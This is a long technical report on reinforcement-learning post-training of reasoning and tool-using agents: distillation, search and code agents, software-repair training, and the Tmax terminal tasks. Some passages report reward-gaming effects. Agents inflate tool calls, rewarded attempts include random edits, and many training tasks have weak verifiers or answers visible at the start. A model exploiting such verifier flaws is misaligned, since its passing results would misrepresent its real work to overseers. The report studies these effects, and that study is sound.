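One objection is that a model given many attempts can guess the right answer by luck. AIME answers run from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have about a 23% chance of finding the answer in 256 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the AIME 2024 problems that it rarely solved. In five of six clear cases, at least one correct answer had valid reasoning. The sample is small, but base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

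A more basic limitation of pass@256 is that few users can generate 256 answers and pick out a correct one. Someone who asks a question once and can't check the answer gains a great deal from a model that is right half the time instead of 2% of the time. Being able to train a model to improve that much is know-how, even if the original model could already produce every solution occasionally.

### When RL extends a model's reach

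Other researchers had reported that RL does create new abilities, mostly on artificial tasks. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tried to explain the disagreement by controlling everything the model learned. They trained small models (100 million parameters) from scratch on synthetic word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic steps, then applied GRPO with problems of different lengths. An answer counted only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

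On problems within the original range, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 steps, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on longer problems by as much as 42 points. RL worked best when the training problems were slightly beyond what the model had mastered, and less well when they were much harder or all easy.

This fits both sets of earlier results. Yue and colleagues had tested mathematics and programming, which were common in the base models' training data, while the more optimistic studies used tasks that were rare in it. Zhang, Neubig and Yue also found that RL could extend a base model's skills to a new context only if the model had already seen enough simple problems set in that context. Almost none was too few, but 1% of the training data was enough. Real models are far larger and have messier training data, so these percentages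 won't apply to them, but the general pattern probably will. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that RL succeeds only if the base model already assigns enough probability to the desired behavior.

A stronger model can supply the missing starting point. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for problems that a model solved only after more than 32 attempts, or not at all in 256. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 such problems and then ran GRPO. Averaged over five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5. This is some of the best evidence for a moderate form of the borrowed-model view, because adding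 a few dozen borrowed solutions produced a gain that RL alone did not.

### Which choices RL changes

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how much of an answer has to come from the RL-trained model. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its average score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model generate answers as usual, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens.

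The base model and the RL-trained model disagreed at about 4% of tokens. Using the RL-trained model's choices only at those tokens raised the base model's score to 18.4%, which recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL. On the 500 MATH problems, the method recovered 87% to 107% of the gain for two Qwen models and a Llama model.

The 4% figure understates the change. An average answer had about 6,200 tokens, so 4% is roughly 250 choices, and each one affects everything the base model writes afterward. The combined answers were almost twice as long as the base model's own.

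The trained model often opened with "Alright", and just forcing the base model to start with that word recovered a surprising 35% of the gain. But simple rules for copying the trained model's habits failed. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" where the trained model often did lowered its score to 4.5%. In a sample of successful answers, about three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording. RL apparently taught the model which continuation to choose at a given moment, which a developer can't reproduce by copying a few phrases.

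Borrowing only some of the trained model's choices also preserved variety. Within 256 attempts, the base model and the trained model each solved about 61% of the problems, while the combination solved 67.5%. This weakens the claim that RL only narrows a model, because the trained model's choices helped solve more problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues caution that their result doesn't show that RL creates solutions the base model could never have produced.

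### What RL adds after good examples

Developers usually run SFT first and RL second, and they often report only the total gain. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) measured how much RL adds after SFT. They wrote a program that generates broken training configurations with log excerpts, and a model had to diagnose the fault and correct the settings. A verifier scored the answers from 0 to 1, with partial credit. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and recorded these scores.

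| Training | Hard tasks | Tasks with unfamiliar wording or parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| GRPO only | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| SFT on 1,200 correct answers | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.830 | 0.858 |

SFT raised the score by about 52 points on a 100-point scale. RL afterward added 0.22 points on the hard tasks, too little to distinguish from zero, and 0.33 points on the unfamiliar ones, which was just detectable. RL probably added so little because the mistakes left after SFT were consistent. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks that the model had not mastered, it got the same score in all three test attempts, and identical scores give GRPO no signal.

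The whole study cost $8.69, and its RL stage was similarly small, with a low learning rate, one training seed and only 60 steps, compared with thousands for *JustRL*. The SFT examples were also perfect, because the program that generated the tasks had the answers. In *Is it RL or Data?*, where the model had to generate its own examples, GRPO did better than SFT. Good examples can apparently replace much of the RL, but for difficult tasks the easiest source of them is often a stronger model.

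### Learning from R1's answers

Many groups made public datasets from R1's answers. According to Zhang and colleagues, the groups mostly followed the same steps. They collected problems, had R1 write solutions, and removed those that failed a check. They usually checked mathematics with Math-Verify, code by running tests, and everything else with a language model. Strict checkers rejected many good solutions. For one dataset, Bespoke-Stratos, checking mathematics with a language model instead of fixed rules raised the share of R1's solutions that could be kept from 25% to 73%.

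The table shows results from training Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion parameters on some of these sets, with DeepSeek's unreleased set for comparison.

| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own | 800,000 | 72.6% |
| AM | 1,400,000 | 72.7% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 68.0% |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 16,700 | 63.3% |
| s1K-1.1 | 1,000 | 56.7% |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% |

The scores are self-reported and have the usual noise. DeepSeek and AM also started from the base model, while the others started from Alibaba's instruction-following version, which learns faster from such examples. Even so, AM's result shows that outsiders could match DeepSeek's distillation within months without DeepSeek's data.

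The two smallest sets both include solutions written by R1. The s1 paper collected 59,000 questions from 16 sources and filtered them for quality, difficulty and variety until 1,000 were left. R1 wrote the solutions for the version in the table. LIMO began with tens of millions of problems and discarded those that a small Qwen model could solve in a few attempts. It then selected 817 solutions written by human experts and several models, including R1.

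Training on either set gave a higher AIME 2024 score than the 50% DAPO reached after thousands of RL updates on a Qwen model of the same size. Since 817 examples are too few to teach a model much mathematics, the knowledge must have been in Qwen already, and the examples mainly taught the model to work through problems at length. This strongly supports the borrowed-model view of small mathematical models in 2025, since Alibaba supplied the knowledge and, in most cases, DeepSeek supplied the demonstrations. But choosing a few hundred useful examples from millions is also a skill, and the groups published how they did it.

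### Accusations of large-scale distillation

Developers trained on R1's answers openly and with DeepSeek's permission. The 2026 dispute is about closed American models, whose owners restrict using their outputs to build competing models. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Anthropic had made a similar accusation against three companies earlier that year.

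In July talks, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to the Reuters report of November 2026. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though it can break a provider's terms of use.

The research fits one opinion in that report, that distillation is one factor among several, better than the US official's claim that it is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Experiments with small models show that training on a stronger model's answers can bring large gains quickly, so heavy use of them would help. But the Chinese companies also developed much of the published know-how themselves, including GRPO and DAPO's fixes. Neither side has published a comparison between a large model trained with a stronger model's answers and the same model trained without them, which would settle the question.

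If the accusation against Alibaba is right, outside groups that build on recent Qwen models would also be borrowing indirectly from American companies. The accusation matters less for the replications of early 2025, which used Qwen models from 2024. Those models could have learned from other models' text on the web, but not from R1's, because Alibaba trained them before R1 existed.

### Developers with their own base models

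The clearest test of the borrowed-model view is to apply the recipe to a base model the developer trained itself, as Xiaomi did with the 7-billion-parameter MiMo. Xiaomi published an account of the process in 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, one version went straight from the base model to GRPO on 130,000 problems, with a reward only for correct answers. Xiaomi reported that this raised the AIME 2024 score from 32.9% to 56.4%, which beat DAPO's score with a model less than a quarter of the size.

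Xiaomi's result depended heavily on its base model, which was unusually good at mathematics before any RL. Xiaomi had deliberately included a lot of reasoning material in the base model's training. It needed a good starting model as much as the universities needed Qwen, but it knew how to make one. Xiaomi was not fully independent, though, because the training material included solutions written by existing reasoning models.

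Ai2 went further in openness with Olmo 3 in November 2025, releasing the training data, code and intermediate versions as well as the final weights, so outsiders can study every stage of training. Ai2 also trained one version by applying RL directly to the base model. But for its main reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, it first used SFT on reasoning written by other developers' models, including Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

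Such openness lets researchers check what RL contributes. Mao and colleagues used the saved versions of Olmo 3's smaller model and found that, as in OLMo 2, correct rewards began to work earlier in base training than random ones did.

The RL recipe has improved base models from Alibaba, Meta, Ai2, Xiaomi and DeepSeek, so borrowed models don't explain its success in general. They better explain the strongest small models, since even Ai2 and Xiaomi, which have their own base models, chose to train on reasoning from other developers' models. If Alibaba and DeepSeek stopped releasing weights, outsiders could keep using the models they had already downloaded, or follow Ai2's published process to train a new base model. They would have to pay for that training themselves, and DeepSeek's base training cost many times as much as its RL.

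## How the recipe was adapted to tool use

The replications of early 2025 mostly trained models to answer a question in one go. An agent instead takes an action, such as a search or a command, reads the result and decides what to do next, sometimes dozens of times. Outside groups extended R1's method to such tasks, keeping its basic loop of attempts, automatic scoring and updates. They published models that had learned to search in March 2025, about two months after R1's release. A model that learned to run code while solving mathematics problems followed in mid-April, and one that learned to repair software with a full set of tools followed in early July.

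### What changes when a model acts

The simplest case is a model that can use a search engine. In *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the model writes some reasoning and then puts a query between two tags. When the closing tag appears, the software pauses the model, runs the search, adds the three best passages to the text and lets the model continue. This repeats until the model gives an answer or reaches the maximum number of actions.

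A rollout is then a single long text, only part of which the model wrote. Ordinary GRPO or PPO would adjust the probability of every token in it. If the answer was right, the update would also train the model to write the retrieved passages itself. Jin and colleagues therefore left those passages out of the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Leaving aside the drift penalty, a rollout with advantage $A$ contributes

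$$\frac{1}{\sum_t I_t}\sum_t I_t\,\min\big(\rho_t A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

to the objective, where $I_t$ is 1 if the model wrote token $t$ and 0 if the search engine supplied it, and $\rho_t$ is the probability ratio for that token. The passages still affect what the model writes next, but training no longer rewards or punishes the model for their wording. With this mask, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 43.1% of questions correctly, averaged over seven tests. Without it, the average was 34.3%. The comparison rests on one run of each kind, but the masked version was ahead on all seven tests, and later projects adopted the same technique.

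A harder problem is that GRPO uses a single final reward to train every action in a rollout. If an agent takes 50 actions and each has a 98% chance of being right, it succeeds about 36% of the time, and most of its failures contain one mistake and 49 sensible actions. After such a failure, GRPO makes all 50 actions less likely. Sensible actions appear more often in successful rollouts, so training still improves the agent on average, but it needs many rollouts to separate the good actions from the bad.

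Successful rollouts have the opposite problem, because useless actions are rewarded along with useful ones. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model whose tool calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem during training that rewarded only correct answers. Deducting 0.05 from the reward for each call brought the number back down, and average accuracy changed by about a point.

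Researchers have also tried to score individual steps. In *ToolRL*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) argued that checking the final answer is too coarse when a model has to choose among several tools and fill in their parameters, so they designed more detailed rewards. In *SD-Search*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) had the model judge its own queries. After a group of attempts at a question, they showed the model every query from the group and whether each attempt succeeded. This information changed the probabilities the model assigned to the words in its queries, and they trained the model to move toward those probabilities when it didn't have the information. A 3-billion-parameter search agent trained this way scored 1.4 points higher on average than the best agent in their comparison trained only on final rewards. Still, *Search-R1* made large gains by checking only the final answer,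 so finer rewards seem helpful but not essential, at least when the model has only one tool.

Finally, each rollout needs an environment to run in. A search engine over a fixed copy of Wikipedia always returns the same results for a given query, and the model can't damage it. But a model that runs commands can delete files or leave a program running, so each rollout needs its own isolated copy of the project in the same starting state.

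### A software repair from bug report to update

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes how this works for a software agent. The company, which rents out computing power, trained the agent with the Agentica Project, the group behind DeepScaleR. They trained it on tasks from R2E-Gym, a public collection of problems from real software projects.

At each training step, the system picks 64 tasks and starts eight containers for each, 512 in all. A container is an isolated software environment with its own files, here the code of the project that needs repair. The model receives a description of the problem and four tools, which let it run commands, search the files, view and edit a file, and declare that it has finished.

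Suppose the task is to fix a calendar program that rejects 29 February. The model might search for the function that checks dates, open the file, and write a short script that triggers the error. After each action, the system adds the tool's output to the text and the model continues. The model then changes the function and runs its script again. If the change has broken another date, it corrects that before submitting the repair.

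The verifier then runs a selection of the project's tests, some of which failed before the repair and some of which passed. The reward is 1 if they all pass within five minutes and 0 otherwise, so a repair that fixes the leap-year bug but breaks one other test gets 0.

When all eight attempts finish, the system compares each attempt's reward with the average of the other seven. If two attempts passed, each gets an advantage of 1 − 1/7, or about +0.86, and each failed attempt gets 0 − 2/7, or about −0.29. The developers list this "leave one out" comparison as an improvement on GRPO. But with a fixed group size, it only multiplies the usual difference from the group's mean by 8/7, so it can't have mattered much.

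The update raises the probability of everything the model wrote in the two successful attempts, including any detours, and lowers it for the other six. The mask excludes the tools' output from the update. The system then loads the new weights into the copy of the model that generates attempts and picks another 64 tasks. Over 200 steps, this comes to about 100,000 attempts.

Much of the algorithm came from the mathematics replications. The developers took the higher clipping limit from DAPO, dropped the drift penalty as DAPO had, and removed the same two divisions as Dr. GRPO. They also extended DAPO's treatment of cut-off answers by excluding from the update any attempt that runs out of time, steps or space for text, even if its code would pass the tests. An agent can fix the bug in its first ten steps and then edit random files. Rewarding that attempt would reinforce the random edits, and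 in the developers' experiments such rewards eventually made training collapse.

The harder work was building the infrastructure to run containers, which a group replicating R1-Zero on mathematics doesn't need. The team ran several experiments at once, with thousands of containers open, and this overloaded and crashed Docker, the program that manages them. The team switched to Kubernetes, which spreads containers over many computers, and stored the project files on each computer in advance so that containers could start quickly. The cluster could grow to more than 1,000 CPU cores, in addition to the GPUs.

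### Why training became asynchronous

Generating rollouts takes most of the training time even for simple agents. When Ma and colleagues timed the training of a search agent that could make at most three searches per question, rollouts took 66 of the 92 seconds in each step.

In synchronous training, the system finishes a whole batch of rollouts, updates the weights, and only then starts the next batch. This works badly when some rollouts take much longer than others. DeepSWE allowed up to 20 minutes for each rollout. If a typical rollout took 5 minutes and 1% of them ran to the limit, a batch of 512 would have a 99.4% chance of containing at least one slow rollout. Almost every batch would take 20 minutes, and most of the hardware would be idle for three-quarters of that time.

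One remedy is to keep slow tool calls from delaying the others. In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran the model's code on a pool of workers, each of which took a new job as soon as it was free. Fully asynchronous training goes further by separating generation from learning. One set of GPUs generates rollouts continuously, while another updates the weights whenever there are enough finished rollouts. The first set periodically receives the latest weights.

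The generating copy is then usually a few updates behind the training copy, and the weights may change partway through a long rollout. As a result, GRPO's probability ratio no longer starts at 1, so the clipping limits don't restrict updates quite as the developer intended.

An agent's early choices make this worse. If the older version opened the wrong file, the rest of the rollout concerns a file that the current model might never open. Correcting each token's probability separately doesn't account for this. A full correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens up to that point, but the product is very unstable. If the two copies' probabilities differ by a random 1% or so at each token, then after 10,000 tokens the product is typically too high or too low by a factor of about 2.7. A few rollouts with very large products could dominate an update.

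Even with identical weights, the two copies can produce different results because of the rounding mismatch that Tang and colleagues encountered in mathematics training. The training software treats the difference as if an update had changed the model, so it adjusts the weights based on a rounding error.

Developers can discard rollouts that are too old, record the probabilities that the generating copy used, and ignore tokens to which the two copies assign very different probabilities. They can also use more precise arithmetic, though this slows training. A strict age limit keeps training stable but brings back some of the waiting, and the best balance depends on the model and the task. The principle is easy to publish, but choosing these limits for a new system takes practical experience that spreads slowly.

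### Learning to search and to run code

Jin and colleagues, at two American universities and Google, trained Search-R1 from Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They used about 170,000 questions from two public datasets and gave a reward of 1 for an answer that matched the reference and 0 otherwise. The larger model scored 43.1% across the seven tests, compared with 30.4% for a version that received search results once, before answering, and 27.6% for one trained by RL without a search engine. It also improved on the five tests that came from datasets not used for training.

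The choice of algorithm made little difference for three of the four starting models, with GRPO scoring about 1 point higher than PPO on each. With the base model behind the 43.1% result, which came from PPO, GRPO reached only 35.0%. GRPO learned faster, but its reward collapsed in long runs. *ReSearch* (2025), published the same month, also trained models to search with GRPO and no examples of reasoning to imitate. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, the two projects' 3-billion-parameter models score within 1 point of each other. Evidently, more than one group could apply the recipe to search as soon as R1 was public.

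ByteDance released ReTool on 15 April, 12 weeks after R1. It gave a model a Python interpreter for solving mathematics problems. Feng and colleagues began with SFT. They collected written solutions from public datasets, including OpenThoughts, whose solutions came from R1, and filtered them using human experts and R1. They then used a prompt to replace hand calculations with code and its output, and kept the examples that still reached the right answer. In the RL stage, a correct final answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, with no bonus for code that ran. The model also saw error messages, so it could learn to correct its code.

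| Training of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | – |
| SFT with code examples | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| SFT and RL, text only | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| SFT and RL, with code | 67.0% | 49.3% |

The version with code needed 400 training steps, compared with 1,080 for the version without it. Its answers also became 40% shorter, because a few lines of code replaced long calculations.

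Tools clearly helped, but probably by less than the 27-point difference on AIME 2024. The text-only version was a weak comparison, since ByteDance's own DAPO had reached 50% without tools from a base model of the same size. On the newer contest, the difference was less than 13 points. Feng and colleagues also trained DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled R1 with the interpreter and reported 72.5% on AIME 2024, but DeepSeek had already reported 72.6% for that model without tools. The test conditions differed, and ReTool's limit of about 16,000 tokens may have lowered the model's score, but the two figures give no sign that tool training improved a model that had already learned to reason from R1.

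### Learning to repair software

Meta was the first to apply R1's approach to real software projects at scale, five weeks after R1's release. To save resources, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, ran no code during training. They gathered about 11 million code changes from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and selected ones that fixed a reported bug. The model received the bug report and the full text of the relevant files, and wrote a repair in a single answer. The reward was between 0 and 1, depending on how closely the text matched the human programmer's repair, or −1 if the format was wrong.

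This applied RL to a software task but did not yet train an agent, because the model never saw the result of an action. The reward could also penalize a correct repair that differed from the human one. Wei and colleagues tried rewarding only exact matches, but these were so rare that the model learned much more slowly.

The best-known result is 41.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a test with 500 real bug reports checked by people. To get it, the researchers generated 500 candidate repairs for each bug and used tests written by the model to help choose one. With 20 candidates, the score was 33.6%. In a simpler comparison, where each model got the right files and a single attempt, the original Llama model solved 5.4%, a version trained by SFT 29.6%, and the RL version 34.8%. Most of the gain over the original came with learning the format, which Llama got right only 12% of the time, so the 5-point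 lead over SFT is a better measure of what RL added. The project also matters to the borrowed-model question because it used Meta's own Llama models throughout, and nothing from Qwen or a closed model.

DeepSWE came out on 2 July, a little over five months after R1. Its training included real tools, many steps, and a reward from running the tests, all of which SWE-RL lacked. Training started from Qwen3-32B and took six days on 4,500 tasks, using 64 Nvidia H100 GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, the GPUs would cost about $18,000, not counting the computers for the containers. The share of SWE-bench Verified problems solved in one attempt rose from 23% to 42.2%, averaged over 16 runs. The agent solved 59% when it made 16 attempts at each problem and a combination of tests and a second model was used to choose among them.

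Together AI emphasizes that it trained DeepSWE using only RL, but Alibaba had already trained the starting model, Qwen3-32B, to reason. DeepSWE also scored lower on a single attempt than Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters that scored 46.6% in the same comparison. Still, a small team achieved a gain of almost 20 points on a 500-problem test, which is far too large to be luck. The team released its data, code and training logs, and the documentation for rLLM, Agentica's training software, includes instructions for repeating the training and the test.

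The team tried four versions of fine-tuning the same model on recorded work by Anthropic's Claude and then applying RL, and none improved after 100 steps. This counts against a simple form of the borrowed-model view, in which imitating a stronger agent is the surest way to train a good one. The team also used the same algorithm to train on two other public collections of software tasks, SWE-smith and SWE-Gym, but the gains were small, often because every attempt at a task failed and the model had nothing to learn from. So besides the algorithm, the team needed environments that were hard enough to teach the model something and easy enough for it to solve some of the time.

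| Project | Time after R1 | Starting model | What the model could do in training | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-RL | 5 weeks | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Write one repair | Similarity to a human repair |
| Search-R1 | About 2 months | Qwen2.5, 3B and 7B | Search Wikipedia | Matching answer |
| ReTool | 12 weeks | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Run Python code | Matching answer |
| DeepSWE | 23 weeks | Qwen3-32B | Run commands, search and edit files | Software tests |

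### What companies disclosed

Chinese companies were training much larger agents over the same months. *GLM-4.5* (2025), a report by Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, appeared in August, almost seven months after R1. It describes a model with 355 billion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. The developers trained the model on 23 trillion tokens, then trained it further using several rounds of specialized "expert" models and RL. It scored 64.2% on SWE-bench Verified and 70.1% on TAU-Bench, which tests customer-service agents. Zhipu released the weights of this model and a smaller one, along with code.

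GLM-4.5 uses about as many parameters per token as DeepSWE, but it scored 22 points higher on SWE-bench than DeepSWE did on a single attempt. The two models differ in total size, base training, RL tasks and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools), so the scores don't show how much of the gap comes from better know-how.

Alibaba's *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) followed in October. It describes a web research agent trained in a longer sequence of stages than R1. Alibaba added mid-training on large numbers of recorded agent actions before SFT and RL. Human-written material of this kind is scarce, so Alibaba had language models write research questions and generate examples of agents working on them. According to the report, paying for every live web request also made large-scale practice too expensive. An outside group can learn a good deal from the report about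 the order of the stages and the practical obstacles, but it would still need tasks of similar quality.

Several other companies did not release those tasks. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) examined the reports on Moonshot's Kimi K2 (released in July 2025), Qwen3, LongCat, DeepSeek-V3.2 and MiniMax M2. All of them describe synthetic data as the core of their agent training, but none of the companies released that data or explained in detail how it was made. The paper, which develops its own method for generating such data, says this lack of detail made it hard to improve on earlier work or compare results with strong alternatives. Raoof and colleagues later found the same pattern in DeepSeek's V4. Companies thus shared the weights of their agent models and an outline of the training method, but mostly kept the environments private.

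### How the results held up

Attempts to repeat the open projects have given mixed results. For *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology, Huawei and Peking University rebuilt ReTool and reported a "slight performance degradation", though the drop appears larger in their figures. Their two 32-billion-parameter versions scored 56.9% and 50.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 67.0% for the original. On AIME 2025, one scored 54.7% and the other 36.7%, compared with 49.3% for the original.

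The replication differed from the original in using DAPO instead of PPO, choosing a version from step 200 instead of step 400, and allowing answers only about half as long. The researchers also averaged over 8 answers per question, which would leave random variation of roughly 2 points, so sampling luck can't explain a 10-point drop. The method did transfer, since the same training raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 10.4% to 40.0% on AIME 2024 in less than a day on 64 of Huawei's Ascend chips. The evidence for ReTool's claim that RL can teach a model to use code is therefore stronger than the evidence for its exact score.

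Search agents have done better. Ma and colleagues trained three of them from the beginning, each with five random seeds, all on 3-billion-parameter Qwen models. The three did not include Search-R1, but they did include AutoRefine, a close descendant that also relies on a single final reward.

| Method | Help from a larger model | Earlier average | Average over five seeds | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
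| AutoRefine | None | 40.5% | 40.4% | 0.8 |
| Thinker | Examples from a 72B model | 43.0% | 42.9% | 0.7 |
| SD-Search | None | 42.8% | 42.8% | 0.8 |

The averages varied little, unlike the AIME scores from early 2025, probably mainly because the tests contain more than 50,000 questions in total. On the smallest test, with 125 questions, the standard deviation was still 2 to 3 points. SD-Search's lead over AutoRefine is almost five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. SD-Search also matched Thinker without using a larger model as a teacher, and with 7-billion-parameter models it was 2.4 points ahead. For this kind of task, a better training method could replace examples from a larger model, although all three methods still depended on Qwen as a starting point.

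A reproducible score doesn't guarantee that an agent will work well with unfamiliar tools. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) tested several released models after changing the set of tools they could choose from. The *ToolRL* model's score fell from 70.4% to 52.8% when the test included duplicate tools, and most of the other models' scores also fell. Each change had a margin of error of around 10 points, but the direction was fairly consistent.

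A model can also learn habits from its environment that the developer never intended. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports an RL run in which the software always returned a result after each tool call. The score on tasks with several rounds of interaction rose from 34% to 58%. But the score on tasks that required two tools at once fell from 69.5% to 0.5%, because the model had learned to make one call and wait. In 95 of 96 cases examined, it made the missing call on the next turn. The overall score fell by less than 3 points, which did not reveal the gain or the cause of the loss.

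RL seems to prepare agents for unexpected problems better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), researchers redirected agents to a different tool or value partway through a task. RL-trained agents nearly always explored further, while SFT-trained agents almost never did. Developers can strengthen this effect by including disturbances in training. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) added tool failures, misleading results and confusing users to some rollouts. On shopping tasks with similar disturbances, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 31.1% before training, 38.2% after ordinary GRPO and 43.2% after training with the disturbances.

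The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to build the tools and databases for those environments, Zhipu's GLM-4.6 to write the instructions, and Anthropic's Claude to verify the results. They trained the agent by RL rather than having it imitate these models, but other companies' stronger models produced much of the material it practiced on.

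## What open agent training achieved in 2026

In 2026, two projects, Tmax and OpenThoughts-Agent, released the kind of training tasks and data that companies had mostly kept private, along with their code and models. Both train models to work in a terminal, a text window for controlling a computer by typing commands. A terminal gives access to almost any program, so the tasks can range from repairing a web server to analyzing laboratory data.

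Researchers usually test such agents on Terminal-Bench. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks that experts wrote by hand, on subjects such as security, biology and machine learning, and a program checks each result. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, version 2.1 repaired 28 of these tasks because outside software had changed, the resource limits were too tight, or the instructions didn't match the tests. Terminal-Bench Lite, a separate set of 100 tasks, is easier and gives quicker feedback during development.

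### How Tmax makes and checks its tasks

*TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) generated 13,565 terminal tasks and used them for RL. The team came from Ai2 and the University of Washington and included Nathan Lambert.

Their program starts each task by drawing values for nine properties. Three, based on an earlier Nvidia project, define the subject: one of nine fields, a type of skill within it, and three to five specific skills. The other six are the imagined user, the programming language, the length of the task, the kinds of command it needs, the material supplied, and how the verifier judges the result. Even without counting the skills and users, there are 30,240 possible combinations.

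One draw might combine the topic of security, a scenario in which a user is investigating an alarm in the middle of the night, the Python language, an audio recording, and a verifier with two sets of test files. Google's Gemini-3-Pro then writes instructions, starting files and tests to fit that combination. The agent might have to transcribe the recording to learn what an attack looks like, then write a filter that blocks every harmful file and lets every harmless one through. Other verifiers require a measured result, such as 95% accuracy, and raising that threshold makes the task harder.

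Tmax's tasks are also fairly difficult. The smaller Gemini-3-Flash succeeded in 49% of attempts at them, compared with 92% for Endless Terminals, an earlier open collection, on a sample of 250 tasks from each. When Ivison and colleagues trained a model on Endless Terminals, they eventually had to generate seven times the minimum number of rollouts to fill each batch, because the model solved so many of the tasks on every attempt.

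Good verifiers were harder to produce than tasks. In August 2026, Yao, Pang and colleagues at Salesforce and Carnegie Mellon University checked the tasks in Tmax's first release for eight kinds of fault and found at least one in more than 60% of them (*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, 2026). Ivison and colleagues then adopted this approach for the latest version of their dataset and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol label all 14,601 original tasks.

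| Label | Tasks | Share | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier too weak | 11,160 | 76.4% | 10,990 |
| Answer visible at the start | 1,592 | 10.9% | 1,018 |
| Instructions contradict the verifier | 441 | 3.0% | 432 |
| Other faults | 283 | 1.9% | 0 |
| No fault | 1,125 | 7.7% | – |

GPT-5.6 Sol also repaired faulty tasks by writing stricter tests or removing the answer from the starting files. The team dropped the 1,036 faulty tasks that weren't repaired.

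The two audits covered much the same tasks, but one found nearly 40% of them sound and the other less than 8%, so the result depends heavily on the judge. The team did not repeat the labeling after the repairs, so the number of remaining faults is unknown. It also skipped the usual step of using a strong model to confirm that each task can be solved. During training, the model failed every attempt at about 40% of the tasks it tried, and the software discarded those attempts.

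### Training on the tasks

Ivison and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B for 500 steps, without SFT first. At each step, the model attempted 8 tasks 32 times each, with up to 64 tool calls per attempt. The only reward was the verifier's score at the end of each attempt. They used DPPO, a variant of GRPO that ignores tokens whose probabilities clearly differ between the copy of the model that generates the attempts and the copy being trained. They also adopted several of the 2025 repairs, including token-level loss and the removal of the drift penalty.

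A run took one to two days on eight nodes (server computers) with Nvidia H100 GPUs. Two nodes updated the weights and six generated attempts. With the usual eight GPUs per node, that is about 1,500 to 3,100 GPU-hours, or $3,000 to $6,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. The team ran the containers on its own cluster. Renting them from the company Daytona would have cost about $3,150 more per run, which could raise a small group's bill by 50% or more. Ivison and colleagues warn that container costs could still put this kind of training out of reach for academic groups.

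Many early runs collapsed after about 300 steps. To prevent this, the team raised the number of attempts per task from 8 to 32, used more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, and made the container system more reliable. To the team's surprise, reducing noise from the containers could make the difference between a collapse at 300 steps and a smooth run to 1,000. The paper makes public the kind of practical experience that had been slow to spread.

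### How much the models improved

| Starting model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.9% → 5.3% | 7.1% → 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 15.5% → 24.6% | 33.6% → 54.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.5% → 29.6% | 49.4% → 65.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 43.6% → 43.9% | 74.2% → 77.4% |

The 9-billion-parameter model's gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 equals about 8 of the 88 tasks the team could run, with each score averaged over three attempts at every task. The gain is about 3.7 times its standard error, so test noise is very unlikely to explain it, but the standard error doesn't account for variation between training runs. The team used Terminal-Bench Lite to choose which saved version of each model to report, so the Lite scores may be slightly too high.

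On version 2.0, the same model went from 21.0% to 33.0%. For that test the team rented containers from Daytona, which often installed software faster and so caused fewer timeouts, so the 33.0% and 29.6% scores are not directly comparable.

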